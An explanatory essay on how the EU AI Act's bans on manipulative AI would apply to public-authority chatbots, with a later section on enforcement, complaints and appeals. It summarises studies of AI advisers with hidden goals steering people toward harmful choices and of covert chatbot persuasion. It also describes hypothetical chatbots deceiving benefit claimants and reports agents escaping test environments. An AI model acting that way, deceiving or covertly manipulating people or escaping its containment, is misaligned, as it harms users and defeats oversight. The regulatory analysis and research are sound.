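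PwC's *Special edition №278* describes a second Kazakh ban, on AI that exploits a person's "moral and/or physical vulnerability". Physical vulnerability would presumably include many disabilities and some effects of old age. It is less clear whether the ban covers poverty and unemployment, though a court could treat desperation about money as a moral vulnerability. The EU's text explicitly names a person's economic situation, so the man with the €300 loan wouldn't need a generous interpretation for that part of his case.

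## How would the ban be applied to a real case?

Public authorities often have good reasons to influence people. A health agency wants fewer people to smoke, and a tax office wants people to pay on time. In the following three hypothetical cases, an authority uses an AI system that writes to members of the public:

- A benefits office's chatbot tells eligible people that the office will probably refuse them and that a refusal "stays on your record". Both statements are false, and some of these people never apply.
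- A health agency's app learns when each user usually smokes and sends a personal message just beforehand, such as "Nine days until your daughter's birthday. Can you get there without a cigarette?"
- A tax office's system tells people who owe tax that they have 24 hours to pay before it takes the money from their wages. They actually have 30 days and can ask to pay in instalments.

| Element of the ban | Benefits chatbot | Smoking app | Tax messages |
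|---|---|---|---|
| Someone supplies or uses an AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes, if AI writes the messages |
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Deceptive, unless the errors are incidental | Probably none, if users know how the app works | Deceptive |
| Material distortion of a decision | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| Significant harm, caused by that decision | Likely | Unlikely for nearly all users | Likely only for some taxpayers |
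| Probable result | Banned | Lawful | Banned if the regulator can show harm to those taxpayers |

### The benefits chatbot: a technique or a mistake?

Suppose housing support is worth €350 a month, and a woman entitled to it applies six months late because of what the chatbot told her. If the office doesn't backdate the payments, she loses €2,100. For someone who lives on €900 a month, that should count as significant harm.

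The office's best defence is that the chatbot hallucinated. This defence is already weak when the advice is about money someone lives on, and the pattern of errors could defeat it. Accidental errors should go in both directions, so the chatbot should sometimes tell ineligible people that they qualify. If it wrongly discourages hundreds of eligible people and almost never wrongly encourages anyone, the errors are hard to call incidental. If the vendor trained the chatbot to maximise the share of visitors who leave without contacting staff, it could have learned to discourage people without anybody intending it.

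The result is less certain if everything the chatbot writes is true. It might mention the 14-page form, the eight-week wait and the checks on bank accounts, but leave out that most applicants with the visitor's income succeed. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices* cite a consumer law judgment, *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), for the point that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. A regulator would have a reasonable case if the chatbot consistently left out the facts that favour applying.

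If the chatbot gave its warnings only to visitors who mentioned rent arrears, the regulator could treat the warnings as exploiting poverty under Article 5(1)(b) and would then have one less thing to prove.

### The smoking app: hidden help

Like the Commission's quit-smoking chatbot, the smoking app is lawful mainly because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. The Commission reasons that the discomfort of quitting is temporary and that the long-term health benefits outweigh it.

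The conclusion seems right, but Article 5 doesn't mention weighing harm against benefits. Its test is whether significant harm is reasonably likely, and a court might not accept that a large benefit outweighs a serious injury. The difference hardly matters for cigarette cravings, but it would for an app that secretly pushed people into a severe diet, which might save some from heart disease and give others an eating disorder.

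Some users of the smoking app may also be more vulnerable. Suppose 20,000 people use it, and its messages about dying young push five users with a history of depression into a crisis. That is one user in 4,000, but the harm is severe, and the agency could have foreseen that some smokers have depression. As a suitable precaution, it could have asked people about their mental health when they signed up and not sent frightening messages to those at risk. If the agency did neither and the messages were manipulative, it would be much harder to decide whether the ban applied.

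### The tax messages: who gets hurt?

The 24-hour deadline is a lie, and it may well lead people who believe it to pay sooner. Most of them lose very little. Someone who pays €480 in tax 29 days early loses less than €2 in interest at 5% a year.

But another taxpayer might use the rent money or take out an expensive loan to meet the false deadline. Someone else might pay tax they don't owe because they think there is no time to object. If 2% of 100,000 recipients are in one of these positions, the messages seriously harm 2,000 people. The regulator shouldn't average that harm over all recipients, since the ban covers significant harm to a single person.

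It also matters who wrote the false deadline. If an official put it in a template and ordinary software sent the same letter to everyone, the ban doesn't apply because no AI system was involved, even though the words and the harm are the same. If an AI system picked which taxpayers received the official's template, a regulator could plausibly argue that the system was deploying the deception, but that argument is untested.

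### Finding the objective and the technique

Evidence that a system has the objective of distorting behaviour could come from design documents, the measures a vendor used in training, and system instructions, which are the hidden text that tells a chatbot how to behave. The European Commission warns that manuals and sales materials usually don't mention a manipulative objective, so the regulator needs internal documents. A target such as "cut applications by 15%" is ambiguous, because the office might have wanted to spare ineligible people a claim that would fail. Evidence that managers kept the target after learning that eligible people were giving up would be much more damaging.

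The regulator should look for more than instructions to deceive. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed them with one of three AI advisers: a neutral one, one with a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, or one with a hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics.

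| Share of decisions that moved to a harmful option | Neutral adviser | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives somewhat different financial figures for the neutral adviser (35.8%) and the one with only a hidden goal (62.3%), but the gap is large in both sets of figures. Adding a list of tactics to the hidden goal made almost no difference. A regulator that finds a harmful goal in the system instructions but no tactics therefore has good reason to keep investigating.

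Telling a model to be honest may not stop it from using manipulative cues. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google DeepMind's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in nine studies. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues to win people over. In another, they gave it only a covert goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies in the first version and 8.8% in the second contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

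Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to find these cues. A regulator could search a chatbot's logs the same way, but it should have people read the results. The model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but only 57% of the time on a harder set labelled by other people. The definition of false urgency also includes emphasising a limited timeframe, so the search might flag a tax office's honest reminder, and someone has to check whether the deadline is real.

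Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, used a method that regulators could copy. Before the covert persuasion began, they collected people's ordinary conversations with a chatbot. They then replayed these conversations with the chatbot instructed to persuade, to predict how often it would insert an argument.

A regulator could replay 1,000 questions from the benefits chatbot's logs, with and without a suspicious instruction, and no claimant would have to see the answers. If the false warning appeared in 300 answers with the instruction and 10 without it, the instruction would clearly be causing most of the warnings.

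### Measuring the effect on decisions

Chatbot logs record what the chatbot wrote, but not what people would have done if it had written something different. The best way to find that out is a randomised comparison. Suppose 4,000 eligible people visit the benefits office's website. Half, chosen at random, use the existing chatbot, and the rest use a corrected version. If 62% of the first group apply and 70% of the second, the existing chatbot lowers the application rate by 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

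This would be strong evidence about the group but weak evidence about any one person. Of every 100 people who used the existing chatbot, 38 didn't apply, and about 30 of them wouldn't have applied anyway. If a woman can show only that she used the chatbot and didn't apply, the chance that it put her off is roughly one in five. Her own conversation with it could make her case much stronger. The regulator is better placed than she is, because the ban also covers distorting the behaviour of a group.

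It would be wrong to keep a harmful chatbot running just to complete the experiment. The vendor may already have compared versions during development. If not, the regulator could recruit volunteers to make decisions about fictional claims.

Experiments of this kind can detect large effects. Akbulut and colleagues asked people for their view on a policy, an investment or a health supplement, and then gave some of them one-sided information cards while others talked to the model. These are the shares of people who switched sides among those who initially disagreed with the cards or the model, calculated from the study's raw counts:

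| Topic | Information cards | Model with a covert goal | Model told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The cards were also one-sided, so the table compares talking to the model with reading biased material, not neutral advice. People's actions changed less than their opinions. In the investment task, 52% of people who saw the cards staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, compared with 60% and 62% in the two groups that talked to the model.

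More manipulative language did not reliably produce larger effects. For policy and investments, the differences between the two versions of the model in the table weren't statistically significant. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with fewer changes of mind. Counting manipulative phrases in the tax office's logs therefore wouldn't prove that the phrases affected anybody's decision.

Results from one country may not apply in another. In a comparison of participants in India with those in the United Kingdom and the United States, outcomes differed significantly in 22 of 24 tests. A benefits office in Portugal should therefore be cautious about relying on a vendor's test on Americans.

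In one part of their experiment, Velez and colleagues paid 2,922 people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had secret instructions either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, a small effect, and about 0.1 remained three weeks later. Visitors to a benefits chatbot also come to discuss the subject on which it is biased, and they may have less reason to suspect a public office.

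### Persuasion is not yet manipulation

These experiments mostly measure whether people change their minds, but the ban also requires an appreciable impairment of their ability to make an informed decision. People can change their minds because they have learned something. According to Akbulut and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the factual richness of a chatbot's answers mattered more than personalisation or the size of the model. A chatbot that persuades people with relevant, accurate facts may be very effective without manipulating anyone.

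The regulator could test for impairment by asking people in both groups a few questions after they decide, such as whether someone with their income can apply and what happens if the office refuses them. If users of the existing chatbot get these wrong far more often, the chatbot has damaged the knowledge they needed to decide. If both groups understand their options equally well, it is harder to argue that the chatbot deceived its users, although it could still have manipulated them through fear or pressure.

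Asking users whether they felt manipulated is a poor way to detect manipulation. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, about 87% of people found the adviser with only a hidden goal helpful. Only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though the researchers hadn't asked about this directly.

### From a changed decision to significant harm

Laboratory studies will rarely prove the "significant harm" the Act requires, because experimenters can't ethically cause it. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measured less serious outcomes. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical decisions and excluded people whose health conditions made them vulnerable to distress, though such people are among those who most need protection. In their financial scenarios, unemployed people seemed more likely to make harmful choices than people in full-time work, but the difference could have been due to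 chance (P = 0.08).

The regulator would need real records. In the example with 2,000 people in each group, the existing chatbot discouraged about 160 of its users from applying. The regulator could contact the people who didn't apply, find out how much money they missed and check for rent arrears or eviction notices. It would also have to rule out other explanations, such as a new job or a move to another city. The European Commission asks for a "plausible" causal link, so the regulator probably wouldn't have to trace every eviction to a particular sentence from the chatbot. But it should be able to explain how the false warning led people to lose money they needed.

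Whether the ban covers a companion app, which imitates a friend or partner, can depend on the harm the app is likely to cause. The Commission says the ban could cover an app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour, but not one that uses human-like features to keep people engaged and is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

Suppose a user writes "goodnight" and the app replies, "Don't leave me alone again." A regulator could test for such replies before anyone is hurt. Akbulut and colleagues describe DarkBench, an existing benchmark that tests chatbots for manipulative design, including flattery and tactics for retaining users. But it tests single replies, so it can't measure the effect on a lonely person who receives that message every night for six months.

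### Chatbots that try to change votes

Annex III classifies AI systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote as high-risk. It excludes tools whose output voters don't directly see, such as software that plans a campaign's canvassing routes. A party's chatbot that openly argues for its candidate would therefore be high-risk but lawful.

The chatbot is banned if it also meets every element of Article 5(1)(a) or (b). *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a system that escapes the high-risk class through the filter mechanism can still be subject to the bans.

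Harm is again the difficult element. A chatbot that incites violence against a minority before an election could clearly qualify. A chatbot that gives 5,000 voters the wrong polling date is a less clear case. They lose a fundamental right and can't get that vote back, which is a good argument that the harm is significant. But the harm isn't clearly physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission mentions harm to society only as something that can compound those types. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the ban could also cover unlabelled deepfakes on matters of public interest.

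Critics often worry that a company could secretly instruct a popular chatbot to favour one side. Velez and colleagues tested a version of this on 3,160 American voters. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

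Part of the reason was that 40% of people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage it. Being assigned to that group raised the chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people the argument reached, which is still small.

The covert chatbot shifted an estimated 1% of votes on a hypothetical ballot, too small to distinguish from zero, while the open conversation shifted 21%. Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to recommend it.

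An effect this small probably wouldn't count as material distortion. But the secret instruction could still help prove the objective, if the company meant to mislead voters rather than just argue with them. The result might also differ for an issue that people often raise, or for a company that trained its model to persuade instead of only changing its instructions. Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits that compare a chatbot's answers to the same questions over time, because covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what the chatbot writes.

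### Cases so far

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have announced a decision or formal investigation under Article 5(1)(a) or (b). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) concerns Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents are about controlling AI agents, not manipulating people.

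The nearest precedents are in consumer law, and none of them depended on AI. The Commission cites *Canal Digital Danmark* (2016), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on misleading commercial practices, to show that a consumer authority needs to prove only that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. This supports the Commission's view that regulators can act early under the AI Act too.

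In *Compass Banca* (2024), a dispute between a bank and Italy's competition authority, the court accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. That would help a regulator challenge the tax messages, because the office couldn't simply reply that a sensible taxpayer would have looked up the real deadline.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority has issued a statement on a practice closer to what Article 5(1)(b) covers, unfair differential pricing, in which insurers charge customers different prices for the same cover. The Commission thinks some of these practices could fall under the AI Act if insurers use AI for them. An insurer that used AI to identify people on low incomes and charge them more could be exploiting their economic situation. The regulator would still have to show that the system distorted these customers' decisions and that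 the extra cost was a significant harm, for instance because they could no longer afford adequate cover.

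## Who enforces these rules against public bodies, and what can an affected person do?

Each member state appoints the authorities that enforce most of the AI Act on its territory, including against its own benefits offices, police forces and schools. Someone wrongly refused a benefit can complain to these authorities, but they can't award it to her. She needs the benefits office to reverse its decision or an administrative court to overrule it.

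### Who supervises whom

The main enforcer is the market surveillance authority, a kind of regulator that EU countries already had for checking products such as toys. It can monitor a system remotely, demand its documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Which authority is responsible depends on who uses the system and what for:

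| System | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A benefits office's fraud score | Whichever market surveillance authority the member state has chosen |
| High-risk systems for policing, migration, border control, elections and the courts | The data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions of independence |
| Any system that an EU institution or agency uses | The EDPS |
| A chatbot that runs on its vendor's own general-purpose model | The Commission's AI Office for the vendor, and a national authority for the office that uses it |

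States have chosen very different authorities for the first row. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks these appointments, lists Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, Lithuania's communications regulator and Hungary's Minister for Enterprise Development. A government minister may therefore supervise a fraud-scoring system, while the supervisor of a border agency's lie detector must meet strict conditions of independence. The Act requires every market surveillance authority to act independently and impartially, but this is harder for a minister whose colleagues run the benefits system.

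The last row reflects a change in the Digital Omnibus, in which the European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If a benefits office uses a chatbot of this kind and it misleads claimants, the national authority can act against the office but must ask the AI Office to act against the vendor. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

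### How many states have an authority?

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted national contact points for eight of the 27 member states on the European Commission's official list. The Commission marked three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision.

The Commission's official list lags behind national law. By 17 June 2026, nine states had designated both a market surveillance authority and the separate authority that approves certification bodies, according to the Future of Life Institute. Four of the nine (Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta) were missing from the list. Another twelve states had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither.

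A later count looks better but is hard to compare because it covers authorities rather than states. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, identified 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Ireland alone has designated 15.

These counts don't show whether the authorities have enough staff. The Act requires adequate money, people and infrastructure, but hiring people who can examine a fraud-detection model takes much longer than designating an existing telecoms regulator by statute. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state that has not designated an authority.

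According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the bans have direct effect, so an affected person can ask a national court to stop a manipulative system even in a state with no regulator.

### What equality bodies can see

Every member state has named the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen, equality bodies and data protection authorities. Hungary has named one and Germany 20. Article 77 gives these bodies access to documents but doesn't make them AI regulators. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, an Austrian government page, explains that their supervisory powers must come from national law.

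Suppose an equality body suspects that a benefits office's fraud score flags disabled applicants too often. Under the original Article 77, it could have requested the documents directly and told the market surveillance authority that it had done so. Under the amended version, it asks the authority, which must get the documents from the vendor or the office if it doesn't have them. If the documents don't resolve the suspicion, the equality body can ask the authority to organise technical tests of the system, as the European Commission's *Article 77* sets out. The equality body must keep what it learns confidential.

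Going through another authority may help a small ombudsman's office that would struggle to get documents out of a large software company. But it makes the equality body depend on that authority, which didn't exist in six states in June. Equality bodies can still make direct requests where other EU or national law lets them.

The European Parliament and Council may also have widened the right. The old wording covered bodies that supervise the use of high-risk systems in Annex III, but the new wording drops that limit. An equality body could therefore argue that it is entitled to see a vendor's reasons for treating a medical summary tool as exempt. The provision on testing still mentions only high-risk systems.

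### Fines, and whether public bodies pay them

Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines for companies, and Article 100 sets much lower caps for EU institutions:

| Breach | Companies | EU institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | €1.5 million |
| Duties for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €750,000 |

Companies that give authorities incorrect or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The cap is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. For a banned practice, a vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €140 million, while one with €20 million could pay at most €1.4 million.

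The EDPS decides on fines for EU institutions and must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, among other things, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 100 Administrative Fines on Union Institutions, Bodies, Offices and Agencies*.

The second row doesn't cover every duty. Article 99 lists the duties to which the €15 million cap applies, including those of deployers under Article 26. It doesn't list the fundamental rights impact assessment or the right to an explanation, so the penalty for ignoring either depends on national law. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the Omnibus closed this gap by letting the Office fine breaches that Article 99 doesn't list.

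None of these caps necessarily applies to a national benefits office. Each member state decides "to what extent" authorities can fine its public bodies, under a paragraph that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. The GDPR leaves states a similar choice, and they have used it in very different ways:

- **Germany** doesn't allow data protection fines on public authorities, except where they compete as businesses.
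- **Ireland** allows them, but caps them at €1 million for public bodies that don't act as businesses.
- **The Netherlands** allows them. In 2021 its data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data in the childcare benefits scandal.

EU member states may set different rules on fining public bodies under the AI Act than under the GDPR. The GDPR lets them decide "whether and to what extent" public bodies can be fined, while the AI Act omits "whether". A claimant's lawyer could argue that the AI Act therefore rules out a complete exemption, though a government could reply that "to what extent" includes zero.

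Such fines move taxpayers' money from one public account to another, and a benefits office that pays one may have less to spend on case handlers. That is a good argument against them, but a fine also attracts publicity and appears in a budget that a minister has to defend. An order to correct the score or stop using it would usually help claimants more than a fine, and the authority can issue such an order even where national law rules out fines.

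### From refusal to court

Suppose a woman applies for housing support. The fraud score flags her claim because the office's records show two changes of address, one of them a clerk's typing error. A handler then refuses the claim on the grounds that the woman "failed to establish a stable residence".

The refusal letter might not mention the score. Once the high-risk rules apply, the office must tell her that it used the system on her. Until then, she can ask for a copy of her personal data, which should include the score. The office normally has a month to reply. Some national laws entitle her to more information. French law, for example, requires an explanation of how an algorithm contributed to a decision.

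She also needs to know why the office refused her. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the conditions:

- The system is high-risk and listed in Annex III, but isn't a safety component of critical infrastructure.
- The office based its decision on the system's output.
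- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her.
- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

A handler's involvement doesn't remove an affected person's right to an explanation under Article 86, because the decision doesn't have to be solely automated. This is the main advantage over the GDPR's right to an explanation. If the GDPR already gives her the same right, Article 86 doesn't apply, but she can cite both in one letter and let the office determine which one it must follow.

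It is less clear how much the office has to reveal. "The system selected your application for a check" accurately describes the system's role but wouldn't help her find the typing error. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. On that view, the office would have to mention the two changes of address. This seems the better reading, since an explanation that hides the mistake is hardly "meaningful". However, the article doesn't expressly require the office to list the factors behind a score.

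According to an opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right to an explanation under Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the GDPR. For example, if the office had used an exempt tool to summarise her medical report, she would not have this right, even if the summary left out the most important sentence.

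### Can she use Article 86 today?

Lawmakers postponed three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. A consumer guide from Austria's social affairs ministry, Sozialministerium (2025), gave that date before the Omnibus changed the timetable.

But the rule that makes a system high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. The benefits office could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can demand an explanation of one before then. It could also rely on the grace period for older systems, which covers the fraud scores in use today and suspends all of the Act except the bans.

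The claimant could reply that the delay was mainly due to missing technical standards, and that explaining a refusal requires no such standard. That is a fair policy argument, but the wording favours the office. For now, she should rely mainly on data protection law and any duty to give reasons under her country's administrative law.

### A complaint and an appeal do different jobs

Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the market surveillance authority. *EU AI Act Decoded*, by the law firm Steptoe, points out that complainants don't need a specific personal interest. A housing charity could therefore complain about a pattern among its clients, and a case handler who had no time to read the files could also complain.

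According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*, the authority must take complaints "into account" and handle them under its own procedures. Article 85 doesn't oblige it to investigate a particular case, give the complainant a decision or meet a deadline. Under the GDPR, which is stricter, a data protection authority must handle each complaint, and a complainant who hasn't been told about progress within three months can take the authority to court.

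Appealing against the refusal is her best chance of getting the money. In many countries she must first file an objection with the office and can then go to an administrative court, which can annul the refusal. She doesn't have to prove that the software was faulty. If her tenancy agreement shows that she has lived at the same address for three years, she may win without anyone mentioning the score.

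It is safer for an affected person to object first and add the details later than to wait for an explanation. Article 86 sets no deadline for the public body's answer, while the time limit for an objection is usually short, for example six weeks in the Netherlands.

| Step | Available today | Once the high-risk rules cover the score |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about the score | By asking for her data | The office must tell her |
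| Get an explanation | Under the GDPR if the decision was solely automated, and under national law | Also under Article 86 |
| Complain to the market surveillance authority | About banned practices, or a chatbot that poses as a person | Also about poor human oversight |
| Complain to the data protection authority | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal to an administrative court | Yes | Yes |

The last column applies to a new system from December 2027. For the score the office already uses, it could start to apply as late as August 2030.

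This route works badly for the woman whom a chatbot persuaded to withdraw her application. The office never refused her, so there may be no decision for her to appeal or for the office to explain. She can apply again and ask the office to backdate the payments, but whether it may do so depends on national benefits law. A complaint under the ban on manipulation matters more to her than to most refused applicants, because it may be the only way to get somebody to examine the chatbot.

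### The public register

Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in the EU database, which also holds vendors' entries. A journalist or charity should therefore be able to find out which offices use a fraud score before anyone complains about it. Systems for critical infrastructure go in national registers instead.

The office's entry would contain its contact details, a link to the vendor's entry, and summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments. If the vendor hasn't registered the system, the office must not use it and must tell the vendor.

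A journalist could then find every benefits office that uses the same product and compare their summaries. If one office expects the score to affect self-employed applicants and another doesn't mention them, the journalist could ask the second office why. The register won't show how many claims each office flags or how often its handlers disagree with the score.

Police, migration and border authorities register their AI systems in a non-public section of the database, and their entries leave out the summaries of the impact assessments. There is a reasonable argument for hiding operational details from people under investigation. It is harder to see why the public shouldn't know that a border agency uses a risk score, or why supervisors shouldn't find the summaries in the database.

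The registration article has the same timing problem as Article 86. It was not postponed, but the rule that classifies systems as high-risk was, so an authority can argue that it has nothing to register yet.

### Does the state police itself?

A government that runs a benefits office also appoints and funds the authority that supervises the office, and helps decide whether that authority can fine it. Under Article 85, a claimant can't force the authority to act. Enforcement therefore depends more on the state's goodwill than it does under the rules for private companies.

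The usual view is that the Act adds to existing remedies rather than replacing them. *Recital 170* states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people harmed by AI, and presents the right to complain under the Act as an addition to them. Courts can overturn an unlawful refusal, and data protection authorities can investigate a ministry without its permission. The Dutch authority, for example, has fined the tax administration.

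The reply has limits. In the same scandal, the fine came eight years after the tax administration began using its risk model. In Australia, people won appeals against Robodebt's income averaging, but their wins did not stop the system for anyone else.

A market surveillance authority could do more than those appeals did, because it can order changes to the system itself. It would also be better placed than a data protection authority to deal with an office whose handlers do read the files but have only four minutes for each. That office may comply with Article 22 of the GDPR and still breach the AI Act's duty to give overseers the necessary support.

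The existing remedies work well for a claimant who wants the refusal of her own claim overturned, but less well for people who want the office to stop making the same mistake. Lawmakers could narrow this gap, without giving complainants a right to compensation, by copying the GDPR rule that lets them go to court if the authority hasn't reported back within three months.
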